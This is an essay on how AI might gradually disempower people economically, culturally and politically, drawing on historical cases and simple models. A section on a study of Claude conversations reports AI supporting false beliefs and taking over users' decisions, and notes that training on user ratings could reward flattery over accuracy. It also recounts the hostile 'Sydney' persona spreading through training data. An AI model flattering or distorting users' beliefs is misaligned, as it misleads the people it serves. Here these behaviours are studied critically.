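Suppose a household spends a share *b* of its income on food, housing and energy. Its income then grows by a factor of *m*, the prices of those necessities change by a factor of *q*, and all other prices change by a factor of *r*. It can still afford everything it used to buy if

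*m ≥ bq + (1 − b)r.*

If a household spends a third of its income on necessities, and then its income doubles and other prices halve, it can still afford everything it bought before until necessities cost more than five times as much. If they cost seven times as much, the same food, housing and energy takes more than its entire new income, and free films and AI tutors wouldn't make up for that.

Something similar happened in the Scottish Highlands from the late eighteenth century. Britain was industrializing and needed wool, and sheep farmers could pay landlords much higher rents than the small tenants living there. Landlords evicted thousands of families, many of whom moved to poor plots on the coast or emigrated. The tenants were no worse at farming than before, and the British economy was growing. They lost their farms because they didn't own the land and sheep farmers could earn more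 from it.

There is little evidence yet that AI is having this effect. American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, while housing investment fell by 3.3%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centers displaced home building. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates and notes that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Both could be right, since home builders compete with data center builders for electricians and loans, but these figures can't show how much each factor contributed.

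AI would make most people poorer in this way only if its operations took resources that people need and can't easily replace, and if its demand for resources outpaced its improvements to farming, construction and energy production. Companies can put data centers and solar panels in deserts, where they displace hardly anyone. High energy prices encourage companies to build more power plants, although these can take years to finish. Temporary shortages therefore seem much more likely than permanent ones.

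Governments would also have to refrain from intervening, though many already reserve land for homes and farms and could reserve electricity too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that without such protection, companies might eventually stop maintaining supply chains for human necessities because other uses of the same resources paid better.

Finally, people would become poorer only if they owned little of what had become scarce. Higher rent is also higher income for landowners, so if everyone owned an equal share of the land, AI companies would pay everyone to use it.

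## Audiences and creators of culture

Spending also influences which films, songs and news stories get made. But culture affects its customers more deeply than a product like oat milk does, because it shapes what they want. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They argue that culture has stayed fairly good for people partly because it has always depended on them, since an idea disappears if nobody holds, repeats or teaches it.

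### How ideas and practices spread

The theory behind this comes largely from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, whose *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) treats culture as something that evolves. People learn most of what they know from others. They favor ideas that seem useful or appealing, follow the majority, and imitate people who are successful or admired. As a result, some practices spread and others die out, whether or not anyone plans it. An idea can spread without being good for people, as when a false rumor travels just because it is exciting.

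Kulveit and colleagues describe two limits on how harmful culture can get. First, a practice has to offer people something, if only comfort or excitement, or they won't take it up. Second, groups compete, and a practice that badly weakens its followers leaves their group poorer, smaller or easier to conquer, so it tends to disappear along with the group. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

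Boyd and Richerson's later work suggests that both limits are weak. In 1992 they showed with a mathematical model that almost any custom can persist, even one that harms everybody, if people punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. With Joseph Soltis, they then used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast competition between groups spreads customs that help a group. Even there, where war often broke groups up, such a custom would have taken some 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

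### Footbinding

Footbinding in China lasted for most of a thousand years. It began among the elite around the eleventh century, and by the nineteenth, perhaps half of Chinese women had bound feet. Mothers wrapped their daughters' feet tightly from about the age of six, bending the small toes under the sole until the foot was deformed. This caused great pain and often infection, and many women walked with difficulty for the rest of their lives.

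Individual appeal did little to prevent foot-binding, because the girls had no choice. Their parents had one, but the political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that each family's choice was constrained by what other families did. Where men expected wives with bound feet, a mother who spared her daughter might leave her unable to marry well. Reformers addressed this by having families pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie's account would explain why the custom ended so fast. In Ting Hsien, a rural county south of Beijing, nearly every woman born before 1890 had bound feet, and no girl born after 1919 did.

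Competition between groups did even less to end footbinding. The Manchus, who didn't bind feet, conquered China in 1644 and tried to ban the custom, but they soon gave up, and it kept spreading under their rule. China's population roughly tripled between 1700 and 1850. Footbinding did enormous harm to women without weakening Chinese society enough for a rival to replace it.

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who interviewed elderly village women, think footbinding had more to do with work than with marriage. Girls who couldn't walk far sat at home spinning and weaving, and their families needed what they made. On this account, footbinding died out when factory-made cloth undercut the girls' handwork. If that is right, girls suffered partly because their work was useful, as serfs and slaves did, and machines helped to free them.

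The two limits therefore rule out much less than they seem to. They may stop a practice that would destroy a whole society, but a society can cripple half its members for centuries and still thrive.

### What AI could change

Both limits depend on people making culture, choosing it and passing it on. AI now writes songs, stories and essays. It also recommends what people see and summarizes articles for readers who never open them. Companies train new models on much of the web.

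What appeals to people could become a worse guide to what is good for them. Websites already test several versions of a headline and keep the one that gets the most clicks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do this much faster and to tailor the results to each person. Harmful material could then become very attractive before people learn to be wary of it, as they slowly did with spam and online radicalization.

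When AI is the audience, material may not need to appeal to people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Even models from other companies would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, though, and people spread much of the material because they found Sydney fascinating.

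AI would probably do more to weaken competition between groups. Today, a country whose people neglected their work and health for an addictive pastime or a destructive ideology would eventually fall behind its neighbors. It might not fall behind if machines did its work and fought its wars. Davidson disputes much of the argument, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he agrees that cultural evolution has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint will disappear once AI makes their labor obsolete.

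A simple model shows what machines could do for a harmful movement. Suppose each follower recruits *β* people a year and lasts *T* years on average before the movement ruins them, while AI accounts recruit another *A* people a year. The number of followers, *N*, then changes at the rate

*dN/dt = βN − N/T + A.*

Without AI, the movement survives only if the average follower recruits at least one replacement, so *βT* must be at least 1. If each follower recruits *β* = 0.2 people a year and stays for *T* = 4 years, each recruits 0.8 people in total and the movement dies out. But if AI accounts recruit *A* = 1,000 people a year, membership settles at *A*/(1/*T* − *β*), or 20,000. The movement then ruins 5,000 people a year for as long as somebody pays for the accounts.

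### Do audiences still decide?

Davidson expects paying audiences to keep culture in check. AI may supply most culture, but if people still have most of the money, they will decide which works succeed. How many people get to decide depends on who owns the capital. If followers of an ideology that favored human extinction stopped producing things, that would no longer make the ideology fail, but it would still have to win over audiences with a strong instinct to stay alive.

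Davidson accepts that AI will exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he argues that people who fall for this will visibly do badly and lose status. Those who choose culture that helps them flourish will gain status, and others, including later generations, will copy them.

Boyd and Richerson's theory gives this last point some support, since they think copying successful people is one of the main ways culture spreads. But people often can't tell which of a successful person's habits caused the success, so they copy harmful ones too. Footbinding, for example, spread from the elite to ordinary families who wanted their daughters to resemble ladies. Copying also protects best against harms that show quickly. A gambling addict's troubles are soon obvious, whereas someone with badly distorted beliefs may look successful for years.

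Kulveit objected in the comments on Davidson's post that the argument treats people's preferences as given, when culture largely determines them. Whoever produces most of the culture could then set the preferences of the people who pay for it. He pointed to anonymous Twitter accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners live mainly on what their posts earn. In his view, these accounts influence right-wing American debate and even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than their owners.

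Davidson answered that people will own and control the AI that produces culture. He added that Musk remains exceptionally productive, and that a meme that left Musk addicted to his phone would not spread so well. Another commenter was not reassured by human ownership, because the owners might be shareholders in companies competing to make the most effective clickbait.

One reader drew a more hopeful lesson from the French aristocrats who read Voltaire and put up with his hostility because nobody on their own side was as witty. With AI, wit would be easy to produce. Even if groups that wanted to hand power to AI paid for 99% of all content, the other 1% might be just as entertaining, and audiences could choose whichever they preferred. This is a good answer to the fear of being drowned out, but it assumes that audiences already have preferences of their own, and people who had grown up with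 the 99% might not choose the rest.

The dispute also exposes a problem with defining alignment by what people want. If culture can change people's wants, it can satisfy them by teaching them to want whatever they get. Many mothers who bound their daughters' feet sincerely wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes preferences but say one can still ask how it affects people's welfare. Welfare seems a better test for culture, though it requires some view of what is good for people beyond what they say they want.

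### Conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that AI distorts people's beliefs and choices. Sharma and McCain wrote the study at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, with two researchers who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

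A chat log rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI supports a false belief, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against the user.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, or whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the AI wrote it.

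Claude models rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. In a validation test, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare, at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message, appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These are probably undercounts, because people may never notice the distortion or come back to report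 it.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the increase. A change in which users leave ratings might explain it, but the study doesn't determine the cause.

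Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They were also more satisfied than average when they had apparently come to believe something false, but much less satisfied when they had acted against their own values, which many of them regretted. This fits Davidson's view that people turn against harms they can see, but also suggests they may reward harms they can't see. Training models to earn such ratings could therefore favor flattery over accuracy. In a test with invented prompts, a scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

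The study covers separate conversations with one company's chatbot, Claude, so it can't show whether the distorted ideas spread from person to person, which they would have to do to change a culture. It also doesn't compare Claude with the friends, horoscopes and websites that people might have consulted instead.

### How much text and music AI produces

By August 2026, AI had written or edited text on about 24% of web pages, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for their errors, partly by checking how often the detectors wrongly flagged pages from before 2022. Since early 2025 the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

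The 24% figure includes both old and new pages, so the share among new pages is presumably higher. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new English-language articles. Visokay and colleagues note that Graphite has since found the share roughly stable through early 2026.

AI text is most common on the least connected websites, which include small-business and personal sites. It appears on 27.5% of their pages, compared with 11.6% of pages on the most connected sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

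These shares are weak evidence of who is in control. A dog-walking business that has AI write its home page still decides what to advertise. AI could have more influence through patterns of phrasing and emphasis that it repeats across millions of pages. Companies also train new models on web text, so new models can pick up these patterns from older ones.

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the French streaming service was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads at the peak. The share was roughly 10% in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). But AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If 85% is typical, genuine listening to AI music makes up less than 0.5% of all streams.

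This is weaker evidence for Davidson's view that audiences decide than it looks, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so its users seldom come across them. Most couldn't avoid them by ear, since 97% of people in a 2025 survey failed to tell two AI songs from a human one. In a 2026 survey for Deezer (2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Of about 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, 57% had at least one such track. The gap suggests that many people hadn't knowingly chosen AI music, though a single track may be a tiny part of a large collection.

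In the same survey, 80% of respondents wanted AI music to be labeled, and 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer promised to add a switch for this by the end of 2026 (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). Such preferences affect what people hear only if a streaming service acts on them. A service that paid no royalties on AI tracks would have a reason to recommend them without labels, and most of its listeners wouldn't notice.

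## Voting rights and the power behind them

If a streaming service refuses to label AI music, voters can demand a law that requires labels. They could also vote to tax AI companies, protect pensions or keep armed drones out of policing. But the vote is only de jure power, so these measures depend on people with de facto power, such as generals, wealthy owners and crowds that could shut down a city, going along with what voters decide. Most people in modern democracies have had the vote and some de facto power at the same time, so it's hard to tell how well the vote would work without de facto power.

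### Promises under threat

Nineteenth-century elites repeatedly gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites did this to prevent revolution. Giving people money would have cost elites less, but they couldn't convince anyone that they would keep paying once the danger had passed.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. The poor can always overthrow the rich, but a revolt destroys part of the economy, and in most periods it would destroy too much to be worthwhile. When conditions occasionally make revolt attractive, the rich can pay the poor or give them the vote. Payments stop when the threat of revolt ends, whereas the vote lets the poor set taxes in every later period.

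Suppose citizens would gain 20 a period from a revolt. Elites can pay them 40, but will do so only in periods of threat. If *q* is the share of periods with a threat, patient citizens, who care about the long-run average, will settle for payments if

*40q ≥ 20.*

If threats arise in a quarter of periods, payments average only 10. Citizens would do better to revolt, so the elites have to concede the vote, which lets citizens collect 40 every period. If threats arise in three quarters of periods, payments can average 30, and the elites can keep power by promising them. Less patient citizens are easier to satisfy with payments, because today's payment matters more to them. If they value each period at *β* times the one before, payments are enough when 40(1 − *β*(1 − *q*)) ≥ 20. With *β* = 0.5, this holds even when threats arise in only a quarter of periods.

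This means that people who can threaten revolt most of the time are less likely to get the vote than people who can do so only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state under Bismarck while Britain and France extended the vote. (German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but the parliament couldn't choose the government.) If the threat disappeared completely, elites in the model would concede neither money nor votes. Automated policing could put people living under a dictatorship in that position.

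The exact cutoff may not hold even in the example, because citizens who felt sure of getting the vote at the next threat might take the money and wait. Acemoglu and Robinson later published a correction to the paper (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) examines the case where elites can choose how much power to share.

Their historical evidence is mostly about timing. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed the Swing Riots, and the Act of 1867 followed riots in London's Hyde Park. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War must explain part of the increase.

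Acemoglu and Robinson's weakest piece of evidence is a quotation from Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 Act, saying that he wanted to prevent "the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows that the quotation joins remarks from two different occasions. He also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a sweeping change in the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, and not an uprising. On that reading, Grey was still giving way to public pressure, but he wasn't necessarily afraid for his life or property.

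### Revolutions abroad and unrest in Russia

The threat of revolution is hard to measure, because elites who make concessions in time prevent the revolt that would have shown how serious the threat was. Aidt and Jensen therefore measured it by revolutions in other countries, which could encourage rebels at home and frighten their rulers. In March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark saw revolution spread across central Europe and made concessions to the crowds outside his palace.

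Aidt and Jensen tracked the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries between 1820 and 1938, and the timing of reforms in a larger group. Each additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in that share. It also raised the odds of a suffrage reform by 75%, which would turn a 4% chance in a given year into about 7%. Countries that were ready for reform may also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad, but Aidt and Jensen calculate that such hidden differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured differences to explain the whole result.

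Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy's rise, largely because gun ownership and democracy are only weakly linked. But crowds and strikers can frighten a government without owning guns, so Aidt and Jensen's evidence seems more relevant.

But it doesn't show why elites conceded votes instead of money. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tested that part of the theory in Russia. In 1864 the tsar's government created district assemblies that could levy taxes and fund schools and clinics, and it decided how many seats peasants would get in each. Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that peasants who rebelled often would get fewer seats, because the government could more credibly promise them future benefits, while most other theories imply that they would get more.

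Across 365 districts, peasants did get fewer seats where they were more restive. A simple comparison showed a difference of only about 1 percentage point, but the records of unrest are patchy. Dower and colleagues therefore estimated the effect from differences in unrest that came from how common serfdom had been in each district. By this method, the peasants' share of seats fell from 48.3% in a fairly calm district to 38.5% in a fairly restive one. Using the population's religious mix, which also affected unrest, gave similar results.

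The evidence went against the other half of the theory. If assemblies served to guarantee future benefits, unrest should have done more to win schools in places without them, but the link between unrest and new schools was more negative there. A simpler explanation for the missing seats is that officials didn't want to give power to peasants they feared. In Solikamskii, one of the most turbulent districts, officials gave landowning nobles more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them.

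### Elites who wanted reform and elites who miscalculated

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that many members of the British elite wanted reform for their own benefit. Suppose a government has 100 to spend and there are 100 voters. It can give 51 of them about 2 each, or build a sewer worth 1.5 to each voter. Promising the payments wins the election because a majority prefers 2 to 1.5. With 1,000 voters, the same money gives each member of a majority only about 0.2, so promising the sewer wins. The original 100 voters are better off after the vote is extended, because each now gets 1.5 for certain instead of a roughly even chance of 2.

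Britain's growing industrial cities badly needed clean water and sewers, and Lizzeri and Persico note that local spending on them rose as the electorate grew. This evidence is only suggestive, because cities were also getting richer and learning more about disease. If they are right, the vote doesn't always need a threat behind it. But it does need elites who want the same public services as everyone else, and owners who could buy clean water and security privately would have less reason to care about public provision.

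*Democracy by Mistake* (2020), by the political scientist Daniel Treisman, examines democratizations since 1800 and concludes that deliberate choice by elites, whether to prevent revolution, win wars or improve public services, could explain at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and blundered. Argentina's generals, for example, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 and lost the war, and Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, held a referendum on his own rule in 1988 and was defeated.

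Sorting cases this way requires judgments about what rulers intended, and many cases could probably fit either category. But the finding makes it less likely that one bargain between elites and citizens explains most of democracy's spread. Citizens' power still matters, since a ruler's mistake matters only if somebody can take advantage of it. Pinochet accepted his defeat partly because other members of the junta wouldn't support him in overturning it. A dictator whose police and army were mostly obedient machines could make far more mistakes without losing power.

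### Can elites take the vote back?

None of this explains why elites leave the vote in place after the danger has passed. In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites can't withdraw it. They acknowledge that coups happen, but think it is difficult to exclude people who already have votes and parties.

Their own account of France shows how quickly this can happen. The revolution of 1848 brought universal male suffrage. In 1850 a new law took the vote from 2.8 million men, and the next year President Louis-Napoleon seized power in a coup. He restored universal male suffrage, but the men who got their votes back had no realistic way to vote him out.

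Elites can also leave elections in place and spend money to regain the influence they have lost. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models this as investment in de facto power, which could mean lobbying, bribery or private militias. A small elite can do this more easily than a large population because each member has more to gain.

In a simplified version, elites spend *x* on influence. Citizens have strength *ω*, which varies unpredictably, and democracy adds *η* to it. Elites get their way when *x* is greater than *ω* + *η*, which happens with probability *F*(*x* − *η*). If getting their way is worth *R*, they choose *x* to maximize

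*R·F(x − η) − x.*

They stop spending when one more unit of influence gains them only what it costs:

*R·f(x − η) = 1,*

where *f* is the rate at which extra spending raises their chance of success. This condition fixes *x* − *η*, so when democracy makes citizens stronger by *η*, elites spend exactly *η* more and win just as often. Suppose they used to spend 30 and got their way 70% of the time. If the vote gives citizens 10 more units of strength, elites spend 40 and still get their way 70% of the time.

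Full offset is an extreme case. Votes make a difference if democracy limits how elites can use their power, or if economic institutions are hard to change. Acemoglu and Robinson also describe "captured democracy", in which elections continue but economic institutions favor the elite.

In the simplified version, if citizens lost 10 units of strength because automation made strikes ineffective, elites would buy 10 fewer units of influence and win no more often, at least until they were buying none. Automation would be more dangerous if it made influence cheaper. If AI lobbyists and propagandists halved the price of each unit, elites would buy more than they needed to offset the vote, and they would win more often even if everyone kept the right to vote.

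### Black voters in the American South

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. While federal troops helped enforce Reconstruction after the Civil War, Black men in the South voted in large numbers and elected well over a thousand Black officials. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect the remaining Republican governments there.

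White Democrats were already using murder, intimidation and fraud to keep Black men from voting when Southern states began adding new rules in 1890. These included poll taxes and literacy tests that officials could apply as they liked. Although the Fifteenth Amendment remained in the Constitution, the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

These voters lost their rights even though Southern landowners depended on Black workers to grow much of the cotton. Landowners benefited if those workers had no say over taxes, schools or labor law. Federal power, rather than the workers' economic importance, had protected their votes, and the federal government lost interest in using that power.

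The economist Suresh Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012) compares neighboring counties on either side of state borders where only one state had introduced voting restrictions. It estimates that the restrictions cut the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10–23%, with no clear effect on white schools. Black workers were about as useful on both sides of the border, so the vote seems to have protected their children's schools in a way that their usefulness as workers did not.

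Black Southerners regained the vote on a large scale only after decades of organizing and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which sent federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% in roughly two years. Again, the right took effect once someone with power enforced it. If people lost their leverage everywhere at once, there might be no outside power to enforce their rights.

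### Voters who no longer work

Retired people are a more hopeful example. Most do no paid work and few could fight in a war, yet the US government spends more on Social Security, its main pension program, than on defense. Acemoglu and Robinson write that in most countries pension programs seem harder to cut than other forms of redistribution.

In the 2020 US election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped cause older Americans' high turnout by giving them money, time and a common interest to defend. When the Reagan administration proposed sudden cuts for early retirees in 1981, there was an outcry, and the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0. Two years later Congress reduced future benefits, partly by raising the retirement age for people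 then 45 or younger. That cut fell on workers, whom the economy needed, while people who had already retired kept most of their benefits.

But votes may not be the main reason for pensions. In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990. After accounting for differences such as income and the age of the population, they found that democracies and dictatorships spent similar shares of national income on pensions. Dictators may also want to avoid unrest, and retired people everywhere can benefit from younger people's leverage.

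Retirees are a difficult model for everybody because their leverage depends on other people. The essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* suggests that retired people keep their power because "the people with the jobs and the guns don't want chaos". If AI did the jobs and held the guns, older voters would lose these allies. They and everyone else who had stopped working would still have their votes. A majority living on public money could easily win elections, but it would have to collect that money from owners who never expected to live on it themselves.

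### Why rich democracies survive

Established democracies in rich countries have an excellent record of survival. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi's *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997) studied 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. No democracy fell with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 dollars, Argentina's level before its 1976 coup. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level, while 39 of 69 poorer democracies fell.

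A perfect record of 736 years can't rule out a small annual risk. If each year is independent, the record is still compatible with a risk of about 0.4% a year, which would end a third of such democracies within a century. Hungary has also weakened the record. By 2019 V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, no longer counted the country as a democracy, although it was a member of the European Union and much richer than Argentina had been. Von Knebel cites research finding that economic development makes democratic decline less likely to start but doesn't help to stop it once it has started, and that only about a fifth of democracies in decline avoid a breakdown.

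How reassuring the record is depends on why wealth protects democracy. Przeworski argues that people with comfortable incomes have less to gain from seizing power than they could lose in a dictatorship. The losers of an election accept the result because their lives are still good and they may win next time. Incomes from shares or public payments could protect democracy just as well, provided that they were widely spread. But every rich democracy in the data also needed its workers, so their leverage may have helped keep it stable, and the data can't separate that effect from the effect of income.

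Settling disputes peacefully does not require letting everybody vote, either. Before 1832, rival groups in Britain competed for seats in Parliament although only a small minority of adults could vote. Owners of AI companies might likewise prefer elections to fighting one another but see no reason to let everyone else vote.

### Is democracy a passing phase?

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that democracy will probably recede over the next several centuries. He notes that states have existed for about 5,000 years and nearly all of them have been dictatorships, while democracy has been spreading for only about 200 years. Some trends lasted that long and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. Others, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have continued for much longer. Garfinkel estimated about a four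 in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies.

One reader objected that a few examples don't show how often two-century trends reverse, and Garfinkel agreed that somebody should compile a proper list of such trends. Without that list, the historical argument gives us reason to doubt that democracy is permanent, but it hardly justifies a figure as high as four in five.

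His more specific economic argument draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's work. Landed elites had good reason to fear democracy, because voters could divide up their estates without ruining the harvest. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefited from some of what voters wanted, such as schools. At the same time, refusing reform became more dangerous as workers gathered in cities and governments came to rely on mass armies. Automation could reverse both changes. Elites would have less to fear from strikes and revolts, and more to fear from voters who lived on public payments and could demand much higher taxes without discouraging anyone from working.

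This explains well why elites might resist introducing democracy. Where democracy already exists, they would have to remove or disable it, which is riskier. Suppose democracy costs elites 40 a period, as in the earlier example, and abolishing it would cause turmoil costing them 500. They would need 13 periods to recover the loss. If automated policing cut that loss to 100, they would need only 3. Automation therefore makes democracy less safe in this example, but how much less depends on how divided the elites are and how many officials would refuse to help them.

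Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion by separating why democracy arose from why it survived. Democracies have lasted partly because they tended to grow faster, win wars and handle information better than dictatorships. Soviet planners, for instance, could never process enough information to run an economy well from the center. AI might remove that handicap, and it could do research and fight wars for dictatorships as readily as for democracies. This is plausible, but it is mostly a prediction about competition between countries. A rich democracy could lose its advantage over dictatorships without its own elites turning against elections.

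Some people who expect human labor to become worthless still think democracy could last, because voters would keep formal control of the state. The state collects taxes by law and commands the army, and neither depends on the goodwill of companies. Owners of capital also rely on formal power, since a billionaire's shares have value only because courts and police enforce ownership. Elections also settle who governs next, which kings and dictators have often failed to do peacefully. AI might strengthen formal control, because machines that reliably follow the law would leave officials less room to ignore it.

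That reply is strongest if the machines obey the law and the voters behind it, since an automated army would have few soldiers left to refuse an order to cancel an election. Voters could insist that courts and rival parties be able to check how military AI systems work. They would have a better chance of getting this while the army still needed soldiers.

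## Legal protection without leverage

Voters might win limits on military AI while the army still needs soldiers, but those limits would have to hold after the army stops needing them. People without power already rely on the law. A court will usually stop a bank from seizing a pensioner's house without cause, even though the pensioner can do nothing to hurt the bank. But the bank obeys because the state is stronger. If the people who control the state want the house, nobody stronger can stop them, so they will obey the law only if they have some reason of their own to do so.

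### Why the strong might obey

The law may protect people without leverage because powerful people need predictable rules for dealing with one another. The owners of AI companies will want courts to enforce their contracts and record who owns what, so that they don't have to fight over it. Once those courts exist, protecting everyone else costs little more. But this works only if owners can't easily write exceptions for people they don't need. Otherwise, they can have reliable courts for themselves and leave everyone else without any.

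A breach against one group may also alarm others. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a ruler takes 3 from group A, and can get away with it unless group B joins A in resisting. Resistance costs B 1 and wins it nothing directly. But if a ruler who succeeds against A has a chance *r* of later taking 3 from B, then B should help when

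*3r ≥ 1,*

which means when B puts that chance at one in three or more. A written constitution helps because both groups can see when the ruler has crossed a line.

Group A needs no leverage of its own here, but group B does, and B has to believe that it could be the next target. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* argues that one condition for a self-enforcing constitution is that it serves all politically important groups of citizens. People whom no institution needs might not be one of those groups.

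Officials may also obey the law because they believe in it. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) review evidence that people are more likely to follow rules they think treat them fairly, but they find this explanation unsatisfying because it doesn't account for where such attitudes come from. Judges presumably pick them up from their training and from colleagues whose respect they want. So this kind of protection lasts only while each generation of officials learns the same values, and while police and soldiers are willing to carry out court rulings.

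Hadfield and Weingast's theory is less comforting for people without leverage. They argue that law depends on ordinary citizens punishing lawbreakers, for example by refusing to deal with them. Coordinating so many people requires rules that are clear, stable and general. If a few owners could use machines to enforce rules among themselves, they would have less reason to keep the rules general.

### Treaties with Native American nations

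The early United States granted rights to Native American nations when they could defend themselves, and then became much stronger than they were. In 1790 the federal government had little money and hardly any army, and it feared that these nations would side with a European power. Congress declared that nobody could buy their land except through a public treaty. Two years later Thomas Jefferson wrote that the government would always prefer sending troops against settlers who intruded on Indian land to fighting an Indian war, because it was more just and cheaper.

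The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why such disputes later turned violent so often. In a simplified version of their model, the land is worth *L* to whoever holds it. Settlers would win a fight with probability *w*, and fighting would cost the settlers *f* and the Native nation *g*. The nation won't sell for less than it could expect from fighting, and the settlers won't pay more than a fight would save them. A peaceful sale is therefore possible at any price between

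*(1 − w)L − g* and *(1 − w)L + f.*

Suppose the land is worth 100 and fighting would cost each side 20. If the two sides are evenly matched, the price will be between 30 and 70. If settlers would win nine times in ten, they will pay at most 30. If taxpayers also fund an army to do the fighting, the settlers' own cost, *f*, is zero and they will pay at most 10, although neither the land's value nor the nation's legal title has changed.

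The army also makes war more likely. Suppose the nation is too optimistic and thinks the settlers would win only 60% of the time, so it wants at least 20 for the land. Settlers who had to do their own fighting would pay up to 30, and the two sides could still agree. With an army behind them, the settlers would pay only 10, and the dispute would end in a fight.

The historical record broadly fits. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, which quotes a New York Times summary of the research, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Anderson and McChesney emphasize the standing army that the government built up from the Mexican War of the 1840s onwards. Settlers could now lobby Washington to take land for them, and officers needed battles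 to win promotion.

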